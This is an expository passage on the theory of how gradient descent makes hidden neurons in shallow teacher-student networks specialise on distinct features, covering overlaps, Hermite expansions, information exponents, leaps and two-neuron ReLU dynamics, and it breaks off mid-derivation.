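# How gradient descent makes neurons in a shallow network specialise on distinct features

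## Two-layer networks, features and what it means for a neuron to specialise

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Gradient descent, the standard way to set them, repeatedly measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, works out which small change to the weights would reduce the error fastest, and makes that change. A shallow network has a single hidden layer of units, called neurons, between the input and the output. Each neuron responds to one direction in the space of inputs, and training changes that direction.

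When such networks train, their neurons often start by moving towards much the same direction, so the whole layer acts roughly like one neuron and the error stops falling for a while. Then the neurons specialise, meaning that they separate and each comes to respond to a different piece of structure in the data. Physicists published a detailed theory of specialisation in 1995, but rigorous results that follow a two-neuron network from its first steps to its final weights appeared only in 2026.

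### The network and its teacher

A network with m hidden neurons computes

f(x) = Σ_i a_i σ(w_i · x), with i running from 1 to m.

Here x is the input and w_i is the weight vector of neuron i, each a list of d numbers. The inner product w_i · x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. It measures how far the input extends along the neuron's direction, scaled by the length of w_i. The activation function σ is a nonlinear function, the same for every neuron. Two choices are most common in the theory. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The error function, erf(z/√2), is a smooth S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. The output weight a_i sets how much neuron i contributes to the sum. Many papers hold every a_i at 1, so training changes only the vectors w_i. Physicists call that version a soft committee machine.

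With real data, nobody has a list of the correct features against which to check a neuron. Theorists get round this by generating the labels themselves. They fix a second network, the teacher, with M neurons:

y(x) = Σ_n b_n σ(v_n · x), with n running from 1 to M.

Researchers feed the teacher network random inputs, record its outputs, and train the student network to reproduce them. The features are the teacher's weight vectors v_n, which are known exactly. The inputs usually have independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance one. Their distribution has no preferred direction, so if the student's neurons align with particular directions, the teacher's outputs must be the cause. The generalisation error measures how well the student matches the teacher. It is half the squared difference between their outputs, averaged over all possible inputs.

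A feature in this sense is a direction, which need not correspond to a single neuron. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use the word for directions in the space of a network's internal activations. They trained small ReLU models that stored more features than the models had dimensions, by giving the features directions that were not all perpendicular. This happened when the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, and it is one explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated features. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), by contrast, proves that randomly initialised neurons in a two-layer ReLU network do specialise early in training on an idealised kind of clustered data, provided the initial weights are small enough. The two results concern different models and data, but together they show that one neuron per feature is an outcome to explain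 rather than assume.

### Overlaps

Three tables of inner products record how far specialisation has gone. In the notation of Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, they are:

- Q_ik = w_i · w_k, the overlap between two student neurons (Q_ii is the squared length of w_i);
- R_in = w_i · v_n, the overlap between a student neuron and a feature;
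- T_nm = v_n · v_m, the overlap between two features, which training leaves alone.

For Gaussian inputs, these numbers and the output weights fully determine the generalisation error. The student's output depends on x only through the products w_i · x, and the teacher's only through v_n · x. These products are Gaussian variables with mean zero, and Q, R and T are their variances and covariances. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) trained a four-neuron student to match a four-neuron teacher on inputs of 784 numbers. The student's first layer has 3,136 weights, but they affect the error only through the 16 entries of R and 10 distinct entries of Q.

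This example has two student neurons and two orthogonal features of unit length. The activation function is the error function, and all output weights are 1. For a pair of neurons stuck in the unspecialised state and a pair that has specialised, Saad and Solla's formulas give the following values.

| State | Neuron | R, feature 1 | R, feature 2 | Q, neuron 1 | Q, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
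| Unspecialised | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Unspecialised | 2 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Specialised | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Specialised | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the unspecialised state, both neurons point along the same line, at 45 degrees to each feature, with length 0.58. In the specialised state, each neuron coincides with one feature and has no overlap with the other. Swapping the two specialised rows of R gives an equally good solution, because the numbering of the neurons is arbitrary.

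A student with all its weights at zero has a generalisation error of 0.333 on this task. The unspecialised pair has an error of about 0.012, and the specialised pair has none. Two neurons that compute the same thing can therefore remove about 97% of the error, so a low loss is poor evidence that neurons have specialised, and one has to check R instead.

Zeros off the diagonal of R are a sign of specialisation only when the features are perpendicular. If two unit features are 60 degrees apart, their overlap is 0.5, so a neuron lying exactly on the first also has an overlap of 0.5 with the second. The general test is whether R matches T after some renumbering of the neurons. In ReLU networks with trainable output weights, multiplying w_i by a positive number and dividing a_i by the same number leaves the neuron's output unchanged, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry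 in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. The length of w_i therefore means little by itself, and a fair comparison uses its direction, or its length multiplied by the size of a_i.

R also shows how much of a weight vector is relevant to the task at all. The features together span a subspace of at most M dimensions, the feature span, and every weight vector splits into a part inside it and a part at right angles to it, the orthogonal component:

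w_i = (part in the feature span) + w_i^⊥.

For perpendicular unit features, the part of w_i in their span is Σ_n R_in v_n, so Pythagoras gives Q_ii = Σ_n R_in² + |w_i^⊥|². In the unspecialised state above, 0.41² + 0.41² is about 0.33, which accounts for all of Q_ii, so the orthogonal component is zero. If Q_ii had been 0.40, the remaining 0.07 would have been the squared length of a component along directions that don't affect the teacher's output. At the start of training, nearly all of a neuron's squared length is in this orthogonal component, because a random vector in 784 dimensions has on average only about 0.25% of its squared length in any given plane.

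### The pull of the target and the push between neurons

The forces on the neurons become visible when one multiplies out the squared loss. Writing E for the average over inputs,

L = ½ E[(f(x) − y(x))²]
= ½ E[y(x)²] − Σ_i a_i E[y(x) σ(w_i · x)] + ½ Σ_i Σ_k a_i a_k E[σ(w_i · x) σ(w_k · x)].

The first term is a constant. The second, the correlation term, is a sum with one contribution per neuron. Each contribution falls as that neuron's output agrees better with the target, so this term pulls every neuron towards the target. The third, the interaction term, couples the neurons in pairs and grows when two of them respond to the same inputs, so it pushes neurons apart. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) compares the neurons to gas particles that move in a common external potential and also act on one another.

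A small calculation shows what each term does. For two ReLU neurons and two perpendicular features, with every vector of length one and every output weight equal to 1, the averages can be computed exactly.

| Position of the two neurons | Constant | Correlation term | Interaction term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both midway between the features | 0.659 | −1.511 | 1.000 | 0.148 |
| Both on feature 1 | 0.659 | −1.318 | 1.000 | 0.341 |
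| One on each feature | 0.659 | −1.318 | 0.659 | 0 |

The correlation term has the same value whether both neurons align with one feature or each aligns with a different one, because it depends on each neuron separately. Its value is even lower, the lowest in the table, when both neurons lie midway between the features. Only the interaction term makes dividing the features between the neurons the best arrangement.

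Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, prove the general version. If the features have unit length and every pair is separated by the same angle of at most 90 degrees, then among unit-length student neurons the correlation term has a unique minimum, with every neuron pointing along the average of the features. This holds for any number of student neurons, so adding more does not help. With other activation functions, the correlation term can have a separate minimum at each feature, depending on which degrees appear in the function's Hermite expansion (its expansion in orthogonal polynomials). Neurons can then specialise without any repulsion, though two of them may settle on the same feature.

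The interaction term contains the product a_i a_k, so it pushes apart ReLU neurons whose output weights have the same sign and pulls together those with opposite signs, whose outputs cancel. It also includes each neuron's interaction with itself, which stops the weights from growing without limit.

The balance between the terms depends on the size of the weights. For ReLU neurons with fixed output weights, the correlation term is proportional to the length of the weight vectors, and the interaction term is proportional to the product of two lengths. If all the weights are 100 times smaller, the correlation term is 100 times smaller and the interaction term is 10,000 times smaller. A network that starts from small weights is therefore driven almost entirely by the correlation term at first, and the repulsion from the interaction term matters only once the weights have grown.

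There is another way to see the repulsion, which Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, put to use. Gradient descent moves w_i in the direction

a_i E[(y(x) − f(x)) σ′(w_i · x) x],

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The other neurons enter this expression only through the residual y − f, the part of the target that the network does not yet reproduce. Once one neuron accounts for some part of the target, that part drops out of the residual and stops attracting the rest.

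### Identical neurons stay identical

Repulsion cannot separate two neurons that are exactly alike. If w_1 = w_2 and a_1 = a_2, the expression above has the same value for both neurons, as does the corresponding expression for the output weights, so both take the same step and remain identical. This follows from permutation symmetry. Exchanging two neurons does not change the function the network computes, so when the neurons are identical, the same change to either one has the same effect on the loss.

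Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Stochastic Collapse* that two neurons with equal incoming and outgoing weights remain equal under stochastic gradient descent, for any batch size, learning rate and sequence of examples. The randomness comes from the choice of examples, and both neurons receive the same ones. Noise added to each weight separately would break the tie, but ordinary training adds none. The outgoing weights must also be equal, because if a_1 and a_2 differ, the two incoming weight vectors move at different rates and stop being equal.

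Conversely, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) show in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that if the loss has a continuous gradient and the steps are infinitely small, neurons that start out different never become exactly equal in finite time, though they may approach equality in the limit. Random initial weights therefore provide the difference that neurons need to specialise, and it can be tiny. Saad and Solla started three-neuron students with feature overlaps no larger than 10⁻¹², and the neurons still specialised. The starting weights also determine which neuron learns which feature. When the student and teacher each have m neurons, the student has m! equivalent perfect solutions, one for each way of assigning neurons to features (2 for two neurons, 24 for four).

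### Gradient flow, fresh examples and fixed datasets

"Gradient descent" covers several procedures, and results for one may not hold for another. The simplest is gradient flow, in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights follow the differential equation dw_i/dt = −∂L/∂w_i. Li and Wu's theorems concern gradient flow on the population loss, which is the average loss over all possible inputs. Training in that setting has no noise, so the initial weights determine all later weights.

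Online stochastic gradient descent, or online SGD, takes steps of finite size and uses a new example for each one, so the student cannot memorise examples. Mei and colleagues argue that this is close to practice in large applications, where training visits each example a few times at most. Individual steps are noisy, but the overlaps average over many weights and hardly fluctuate when the input dimension is large. For smooth, bounded activation functions, Goldt and colleagues proved that over any fixed stretch of training the overlaps follow a set of ordinary differential equations, with deviations that shrink like one over the square root of the input dimension. These equations differ from those of gradient flow only in that the equation for Q has an extra term proportional to the square of the learning rate, which comes from the finite size of the steps and becomes negligible as the learning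 rate goes to zero.

Training on a fixed dataset means going over the same n examples repeatedly. The loss still splits into the same three terms, with averages taken over the dataset instead of all inputs, and permutation symmetry still holds. But a low loss no longer implies that the network has learned the features, because a network with enough neurons can fit n examples without learning them.

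### Lazy training and feature learning

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) generated labels for 15 points in the plane with a three-neuron ReLU teacher and trained a 20-neuron student on them twice, changing only the scale of the random initial weights. With small initial weights, the student's neurons moved far and ended up along the teacher's three directions, while with large ones they barely moved. The training loss came close to zero in both runs.

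The second run is lazy training. When the initial weights are large, tiny changes to many of them add up to a large change in the output, and the network fits the data before any weight vector has turned appreciably. Throughout such a run the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w_0) + ∇f(x; w_0) · (w − w_0),

where w stands for all the weights together and w_0 for their initial values. This is linear regression on the quantities ∇f(x; w_0), which the random starting weights fix once and for all. Statisticians know it as a kernel method. It is fast and easy to analyse, but it learns no features. In Chizat and colleagues' experiments with 100-dimensional inputs, 50 neurons and 1,000 examples, the error on new data rose as the initial weights grew, until it levelled off at exactly the performance of the linear approximation.

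They also found a gap in image classification. On CIFAR-10, a widened version of the convolutional network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. Some of that gap reflects slow optimisation, since the lazy network classified only 61.0% of its training images correctly. Even so, lazy training is unlikely to explain the ordinary network's success.

A network of the same width can be in either regime, depending on the scale of its output. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) repeat the planar experiment with 200 student neurons and vary only a multiplier on the network's output. When the multiplier is 0.1, the weight vectors grow and cluster around the teacher's directions. When it is 30, they stay in place, but the loss still falls. For a network to count as learning features, Simon, Kunin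 and colleagues require at least that its hidden neurons' responses to a given input change from their initial values.

Specialisation requires considerably more than that minimum condition. The unspecialised pair in the first table meets the condition easily, since both neurons turned from random directions to lie entirely within the feature span, but they still do the same job. Specialisation is impossible under lazy training and possible but not guaranteed with small initial weights. When the initial weights are small, the correlation term dominates early training, and its shape determines whether the neurons all move towards the average of the features or towards separate features.

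## How the polynomial order of the loss makes a neuron average features or choose one

With Gaussian inputs, the correlation term is a polynomial in the neuron's overlaps with the features, and its shape depends on the activation function. The degree-1 part pulls the neuron towards the average of the features. The degree-2 part pulls it into the span of the features but, when the features are perpendicular, has the same value in every direction within that span. The parts of degree 3 and above pull it towards a single feature.

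### The correlation term as a polynomial

The Hermite polynomials are a family with one polynomial of each degree. The first four, scaled so that each has an average square of 1 when z is a standard Gaussian variable, are

h_0(z) = 1, h_1(z) = z, h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

The product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. The usual activation functions are all weighted sums of these polynomials, σ(z) = Σ_p α_p h_p(z), called Hermite expansions. The coefficient α_p is the average of σ(z) h_p(z).

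For two unit vectors w and v and a Gaussian input x, the polynomials satisfy

E[h_p(w · x) h_q(v · x)] = (w · v)^p if p = q, and 0 otherwise.

So when one multiplies a student neuron's output by a teacher neuron's and averages, different degrees never mix, and degree p contributes the p-th power of the overlap. Şimşek, Bendjeddou and Hsu (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, use this to write down the loss of a single neuron. They keep the neuron at length 1 and drop the interaction term from the squared loss, which leaves the correlation loss. For M features of length 1 it is

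L(u) = C − Σ_p α_p β_p Σ_n u_n^p,

where u_n = w · v_n is the overlap with feature n, α_p and β_p are the Hermite coefficients of the student's and the teacher's activation functions, and C is a constant. If the two functions are the same, α_p β_p is a square and cannot be negative. Gradient descent then lowers the loss by making the sums Σ_n u_n^p larger.

These sums already show what each degree favours. The table gives their values for a unit neuron inside the span of perpendicular features.

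| Degree p | Neuron on one feature | Midway between 2 features | On the average of 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

At degree 1, the sum is largest when the neuron points along the average of the features, and its advantage over a single feature grows with the number of features. At degree 2, the sum is the neuron's squared length, by Pythagoras, so it is the same for every direction in the features' span. From degree 3 upwards, the sum is larger when the neuron points along a single feature than along the average.

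ReLU has terms of degree 1 and every even degree, with squared coefficients of about 0.159 at degree 0, 0.25 at degree 1, 0.080 at degree 2 and 0.007 at degree 4. When a ReLU neuron moves from one feature to the midpoint between two, the degree-1 term increases its agreement with the target by 0.104, while the terms of degree 4 and above reduce it by only 0.007 in total. This is why the correlation term for two ReLU neurons, worked out earlier, was lowest with both neurons at the midpoint. Degree 1 dominates the error function even more. That function has only odd-degree terms, and the degree-1 term makes up about 95% of its average square.

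### How a small lead grows or disappears

The same polynomial governs the neuron's path. Gradient descent on the correlation loss moves w in the direction

Σ_p p α_p β_p Σ_n u_n^(p−1) v_n,

after which the neuron is rescaled to length 1. Suppose that the features are perpendicular and only one degree is present, and ignore the rescaling for now. Each overlap then grows independently of the others, at a rate proportional to u_n^(p−1).

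Suppose a neuron starts with an overlap of 0.12 with feature 1 and 0.10 with feature 2, a 20% lead for feature 1. The table shows its overlap with feature 2 when its overlap with feature 1 reaches 0.50.

| Degree | Growth rate proportional to | Overlap with feature 2 | Ratio of the two overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a constant | 0.48 | 1.04 |
| 2 | u | 0.42 | 1.20 |
| 3 | u² | 0.27 | 1.83 |
| 4 | u³ | 0.17 | 2.94 |

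At degree 1, both overlaps gain the same 0.38, so the gap stays at 0.02 and soon becomes small relative to the overlaps themselves. At degree 2, both grow at the same relative rate, which preserves their ratio. At degree 3, the relative growth rate rises with the overlap, and the difference between the reciprocals stays constant at 1/0.10 − 1/0.12 = 1.67. When the larger overlap reaches 0.50, its reciprocal is 2, so the other's reciprocal is 3.67 and its overlap is 0.27.

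Rescaling the neuron slows the growth of its overlaps and keeps them from exceeding 1. It multiplies them all by the same number, so it doesn't change the ratios between them.

### The information exponent and the length of the search

A randomly initialised unit neuron has overlaps of about 1/√d with the features, or about 0.01 when the input has d = 10,000 entries. Higher powers of 0.01 are far smaller, so the lowest-degree term dominates at first. In *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) named that degree the information exponent. It is the lowest degree above zero with a non-zero coefficient in the Hermite expansion.

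The exponent determines how long a neuron stays near its starting point. If a single overlap u starts at 1/√d and grows at the rate u^(p−1), this time is proportional to d^(p/2−1) for p ≥ 3 and to log d for p = 2. A theorem by Şimşek and colleagues extends these times to several features. The features may lie at any angles up to 90 degrees, provided that they are few compared with d and that the neuron starts with a positive overlap with each.

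| Information exponent | Examples | Search time under gradient flow | Examples needed by online SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, sigmoid, z³ | constant | about d |
| 2 | z², absolute value | log d | about d log d |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | √d | about d² |
| p (3 or more) | h_p | d^(p/2−1) | about d^(p−1) |

The last column comes from Ben Arous and colleagues, who studied one neuron learning one feature and proved that these thresholds are sharp up to logarithmic factors. Online SGD needs many more steps than the gradient-flow times might suggest, because each single-example gradient is noisy. The steps must be small enough to keep the accumulated noise from swamping a starting overlap of 1/√d, so training takes more of them.

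The exponent can change abruptly with the activation function. Both z and z³ have exponent 1, but z³ − 3z has exponent 3, because the subtraction removes the degree-1 part exactly. In simulations with 3,000-dimensional inputs, Ben Arous and colleagues used 100 examples per input dimension for z² and 30,000 for z³ − 3z. The search used nearly all of these examples. When they started the neuron at an overlap of 0.5 instead, it converged quickly with either function.

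A low exponent hinders specialisation, because the degree-1 signal acts on a neuron fastest but also removes the differences between overlaps. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a single very large gradient step. If the step uses a batch of about d examples, the whole layer learns only one direction, which comes from the linear part of the target. The neurons can specialise on several directions in one step only if the batch has at least about d² examples, enough to make the degree-2 signal visible above the noise.

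### Degree 2 finds the span and higher degrees pick the direction

Real activation functions mix degrees, and different degrees can do different parts of the work. Ren and Lee (2025), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, analyse a target with a degree-2 part and a higher part whose lowest degree is q, with no degree-1 part at all. The features are perpendicular and equally strong. In the simplest case, where the activation function is h_2 + h_q, gradient flow on the correlation loss gives

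d(u_n²)/dt = (4 + 2q u_n^(q−2) − K) u_n².

The 4 comes from degree 2, the next term from degree q, and K from keeping the neuron at length 1. K changes over time but is the same for every direction. Dividing both sides by u_n² gives the growth rate of log u_n², and subtracting the rate for feature n from the rate for feature m gives

d/dt log(u_m² / u_n²) = 2q (u_m^(q−2) − u_n^(q−2)).

Both the 4 and the K cancel, so the degree-2 part does not change the ratio between two overlaps, however strong that part is. Only the higher-degree part can turn a neuron towards one feature.

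Degree 2 can still separate the feature span from everything else. The squared length of the orthogonal component obeys the same equation without the 4 or the q term, so it changes at the rate −K. The ratio of the squared length inside the span to the squared length outside therefore grows by a factor of at least e⁴ per unit of time. This ratio starts near M/d, so it reaches order 1 within about ¼ log(d/M) units of time, which is a little over one unit for 10 features in 1,000 dimensions.

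During this first stage the overlaps with individual features stay small, and the right-hand side of the ratio equation is close to zero. The feature that leads at initialisation keeps nearly the same relative lead until the neuron reaches the span. In the second stage the higher-degree part amplifies that lead until the neuron lies along the leading feature. This stage starts from a much better position than a random one, because most of the neuron's squared length now lies within M dimensions instead of d. Its largest squared overlap is at least of order 1/M, up from order 1/d at initialisation.

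This head start greatly reduces the number of examples needed. The number of online SGD steps is the time that gradient flow would take divided by the step size, and both improve. Up to constants and logarithmic factors:

- with a degree-2 part, the time is M^(q/2−1) and the largest safe step size is 1/(d M^(q/2)), which gives d · M^(q−1) examples;
- without one, the time is d^(q/2−1) and the step size is 1/(M d^(q/2)), which gives M · d^(q−1) examples.

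For 10 features, 1,000 dimensions and q = 4, that is a million examples against ten billion. Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) proved the larger count for targets with information exponent above 2 in *Learning sum of diverse features*. Their features need only be nearly perpendicular, as randomly drawn features are with high probability if their number grows more slowly than √d. Even the larger count compares well with lazy training, because a kernel method needs about d^r examples to learn a polynomial of degree r, however low its information exponent.

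The comparison also shows that the information exponent is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Ren and Lee point out that h_2 and h_2 + h_4 both have exponent 2. Online SGD finds all the features with h_2 + h_4, but no algorithm can identify them with h_2 alone, because any other set of perpendicular directions in the same span produces the same target.

These theorems don't cover ReLU or the error function, because both have a degree-1 term. Ren and Lee's result also depends on the features having equal strength. If their strengths differ, the degree-2 part of the correlation loss can pull every neuron to the strongest feature.

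### Leaps

Some targets contain products such as z_1 z_2, where z_1 and z_2 are the input's components along two different directions, and so are not sums of functions of one feature each. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, generalise the information exponent to these targets with a number they call the leap. To compute it, one writes the target as a sum of products of Hermite polynomials, in some order. For each product, one adds up the degrees of the directions that did not appear in earlier products, and then takes the largest of these totals. The leap is the smallest value this maximum can take over all possible orders.

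The product z_1 z_2 z_3 z_4 has leap 4, because a network has to find all four directions at once. Adding z_1, z_1 z_2 and z_1 z_2 z_3 to the target lowers the leap to 1. Once the network has learned z_1, the product z_1 z_2 behaves like a degree-1 signal for z_2, and the longer products then do the same for z_3 and z_4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online SGD needs about d^(leap − 1) steps, and never fewer than about d.

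In one experiment they trained 300 neurons on inputs of 100 random signs. The target was the sum of the first relevant input, z_1, and three products, of the first 5, the first 9 and the first 14 relevant inputs. The error dropped suddenly each time the network learned a new group of inputs, and plateaued in between. Their proof covers only a representative class of functions of Gaussian inputs. It also assumes a modified form of SGD that trains the layers one after the other, and requires the leaps to grow as training proceeds.

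The leap also helps to explain how neurons can separate after degree 1 has brought them together. Suppose that the target is a sum over two perpendicular features of an activation function with degrees 1 and 3. Let s = (z_1 + z_2)/√2 be the component of the input along the average of the features, and r = (z_1 − z_2)/√2 the component along their difference. The degree-1 part of the target is proportional to s and contains no trace of r. The degree-3 part is proportional to

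(s³ − 3s) + 3s(r² − 1).

Once the network has learned s, the second term acts as a degree-2 signal for r, the direction that distinguishes the two features, so moving from the average to the separate features is a leap of 2. The definition would give a misleading leap of only 1 in the coordinates z_1 and z_2. For Gaussian inputs, Abbe and colleagues propose a version of the definition that does not depend on the choice of axes.

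### Which feature a neuron ends on

When the information exponent is 3 or more and the features are perpendicular, Şimşek and colleagues prove that each neuron converges to the feature it overlapped with most at the start. The proof tracks the gap between the largest overlap and each of the others. A gap that starts positive never shrinks, and the leading feature is the only resting point compatible with that. If several overlaps tie for largest, the neuron converges to the average of the tied features, but random initialisation produces an exact tie with probability zero. The theorem assumes that all starting overlaps are positive. For even activation functions the signs do not matter, and the neuron converges to the feature with the largest overlap in absolute value, or to its opposite. The theorem also holds for exponent 2 if a higher-degree term is present to break the symmetry.

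The resting points have a counterpart in linear algebra. A tensor of order p is an array of numbers with p indices, as a matrix is an array with two. From the features one can build the tensor T whose entry at position (i_1, …, i_p) is the sum over n of the product of entries i_1, …, i_p of v_n. Recovering the vectors v_n from T is called tensor decomposition. A unit vector w is an eigenvector of T if

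Σ_n u_n^(p−1) v_n = λw

for some number λ. The left-hand side is, up to a constant, the gradient direction for a target of degree p. If it is parallel to w, the gradient can only change the neuron's length, which the rescaling undoes, so the neuron stays where it is. The resting points of the neuron are therefore exactly the eigenvectors of T.

For M perpendicular features and odd p, there are 2^M − 1 isolated resting points, one for the equal-weight average of each non-empty subset of the features. With 10 features there are 1,023 resting points, and only 10 of them are single features, yet a neuron that starts at random with positive overlaps converges to one of those 10. At p = 2 the tensor is an ordinary matrix, the projection onto the feature span. Every vector in the span is an eigenvector of this matrix with the same eigenvalue, so the degree-2 term favours no direction within the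 span.

Power iteration, a standard algorithm for tensor decomposition, finds one eigenvector, subtracts it from the tensor and starts again. Gradient flow on the correlation loss moves all the neurons at once but has no subtraction step, so several neurons can converge to the same feature. With two neurons and two features, both neurons converge to the same feature half the time. With ten of each, the chance that every feature has a neuron that converges to it is about 0.04%.

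The remedy under this loss is to add neurons. Each neuron is equally likely to start nearest to any of the M features, so finding how many neurons are needed is the coupon collector's problem of how many random draws it takes to see all M coupons. With m neurons, the probability that some feature has no neuron is at most M e^(−m/M), which becomes small once m exceeds M log M by a constant factor. For 10 features, M log M is about 23, and 46 neurons bring the bound down to 10%. A fixed number of neurons per feature is not enough for a guarantee. With four times as many neurons as features, the probability of missing one stays above roughly 1.8% however many features there are.

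### Features that are not perpendicular

If the features lean towards one another, a direction between them overlaps well with all of them, and averaging becomes more attractive even at high degrees. Şimşek and colleagues work out when this happens for M features with the same inner product ρ between every pair. The average of the features is always a resting point. For a target of a single degree p of at least 3, they prove that it changes from a saddle point to a local minimum at

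ρ_c = (p − 2)/(M + p − 2).

Below this value, moving a neuron that is close to the average towards one feature can still lower the loss. Above it, every small move away from the average raises the loss, so the neuron stays near the average.

| Degree | Threshold, 2 features | Threshold, 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 (71°) | 0.09 (85°) |
| 4 | 0.50 (60°) | 0.17 (80°) |

With ten features and degree 3, the average becomes a minimum once the features are about five degrees short of perpendicular. The threshold is c/(c + M) with c = p − 2, so it rises with the degree p and falls towards zero as the number of features M grows. At p = 2 the threshold is zero, which agrees with a direct calculation. For any positive ρ, the degree-2 part of the loss is lowest at the average, so it is neutral between directions in the span only when the features are perpendicular. If the target mixes several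 degrees, the average is certainly a saddle point when ρ is below the threshold for the lowest degree and a minimum when ρ is above the threshold for the highest.

A local minimum may not attract neurons that start far from it. But in simulations with two features, neurons switched abruptly from converging to their nearest feature to converging to the average when the inner product between the features rose past a value close to ρ_c. Above that value, adding neurons would not help, because they would all converge to the average.

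### Loss functions with polynomial tails

The degrees in this section come from the activation functions, while the loss is the squared error or its correlation part. A loss that is a higher power of the error, such as the fourth, would not split into the same correlation and interaction terms, because expanding it gives products of up to four neurons' outputs. Some classification losses have polynomial tails, which decay like z^(−b) as an example moves a distance z to the correct side of the decision boundary. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, prove that for a linear classifier on separable data, an exponential tail leads gradient descent to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest training example. A polynomial tail also leads to a definite direction, but for some datasets of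 n examples the margin is only about n^(−1/(b+1)), although a margin that does not shrink with n is possible. For b = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is about 0.01. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, show that polynomial tails have an advantage when some classes are rare, because the final direction depends on how heavily one weights each example. Under an exponential tail, the weights do not affect the final direction. Their proof is for linear classifiers, and their evidence for neural networks comes from experiments on two image datasets. Neither paper addresses how hidden neurons divide features between them. The power of the activation function also matters in results about noisy data, covered later, where it affects how a network separates signal from noise.

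### What changes when neurons interact

Researchers use the correlation loss because it removes the interaction term, so each neuron moves independently of the others. Oko and colleagues say they chose it for this reason. The correlation loss approximates the squared loss well only while the weights are small.

Şimşek and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten neurons and two perpendicular features. They trained under both losses from the same starting point, where no neuron was nearest to one of the features. That feature stayed without a neuron under the correlation loss, but under the squared loss, repulsion pushed some neurons over to it. The coupon-collector count therefore probably overstates the number of neurons that ordinary training needs, though only their simulations support this.

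Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, prove that the network still learns the target degree by degree when its neurons interact. They train on the squared loss from initial weights of ordinary size, so the neurons affect one another from the start. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the network fits the constant part of the target in time about 1/M, the degree-2 part in time about 1, and the parts of degree 4 and above in time about M.

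However, the mechanism differs from the one under the correlation loss, where each neuron's largest overlap grows without affecting any other neuron. In Zhou and colleagues' setting, fitting the constant part fixes the total squared length of all the weight vectors, so after that some weights can grow only if others shrink. Squared length moves first from irrelevant directions into the feature span, and then from neurons that lie between features to neurons aligned with a single feature. The equations resemble ecologists' equations for species competing for the same resources. The theorem requires a slightly modified gradient flow and at least d³ neurons, but plain gradient descent showed the same stages in an experiment with 250 neurons, 20 features and 100 input dimensions.

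Zhou and colleagues assume an even activation function, which has no degree-1 part. Their theorem covers ReLU only if the neurons start in pairs with opposite weight vectors. The two ReLUs in each pair then sum to an absolute value, so their degree-1 parts cancel. Without that pairing, the degree-1 part pulls ReLU neurons towards the average of the features, and they can separate only through the interaction term.

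## Two ReLU neurons: moving together to the average, then splitting

The smallest network in which this happens has two ReLU neurons, and its target has two features. Li and colleagues follow its training from small initial weights to the final solution. Most earlier proofs avoided the problem by using targets with no degree-1 part, removing that part from the labels, or starting the neurons close to the solution.

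The target is

y(x) = ReLU(v_1 · x) + ReLU(v_2 · x),

where v_1 and v_2 have length 1 and the angle φ between them is at most 90 degrees. The student has the same form, with weight vectors w_1 and w_2, and both its output weights stay at 1. The inputs are Gaussian, and training is gradient flow on the population loss.

### The bisector and the splitting direction

Two perpendicular directions in the plane of the features matter most. The bisector e₊ points along v_1 + v_2, midway between the features, and the splitting direction e₋ points along v_1 − v_2. Both have length 1, and

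v_1 = cos(φ/2) e₊ + sin(φ/2) e₋,
v_2 = cos(φ/2) e₊ − sin(φ/2) e₋.

The two features have the same component along the bisector and differ only along the splitting direction, e₋. A neuron with no component along e₋ overlaps equally with both features, so the two neurons can specialise only by moving apart along e₋.

Let z₊ and z₋ be the components of the input along these two directions. Exchanging the two features reverses the sign of z₋ but leaves the target unchanged, so the target's Hermite expansion contains only terms of even degree in z₋. The expansion has a degree-1 term along the bisector, cos(φ/2) z₊, while the lowest-degree term in z₋ alone has degree 2 and coefficient sin²(φ/2)/√π. For perpendicular features the two coefficients are 0.71 and 0.28. In the terms of the previous section, the bisector is a leap of 1 and the splitting direction is a leap of 2.

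The difference in degree matters more than the difference in coefficients. A degree-2 pull is proportional to the neuron's existing overlap, so with 10,000 input dimensions, the pull along the splitting direction starts more than a hundred times weaker than the pull along the bisector.

### Both neurons turn to the bisector

Write ŵ_1 for the direction of the first neuron, meaning w_1 divided by its length. It changes at the rate

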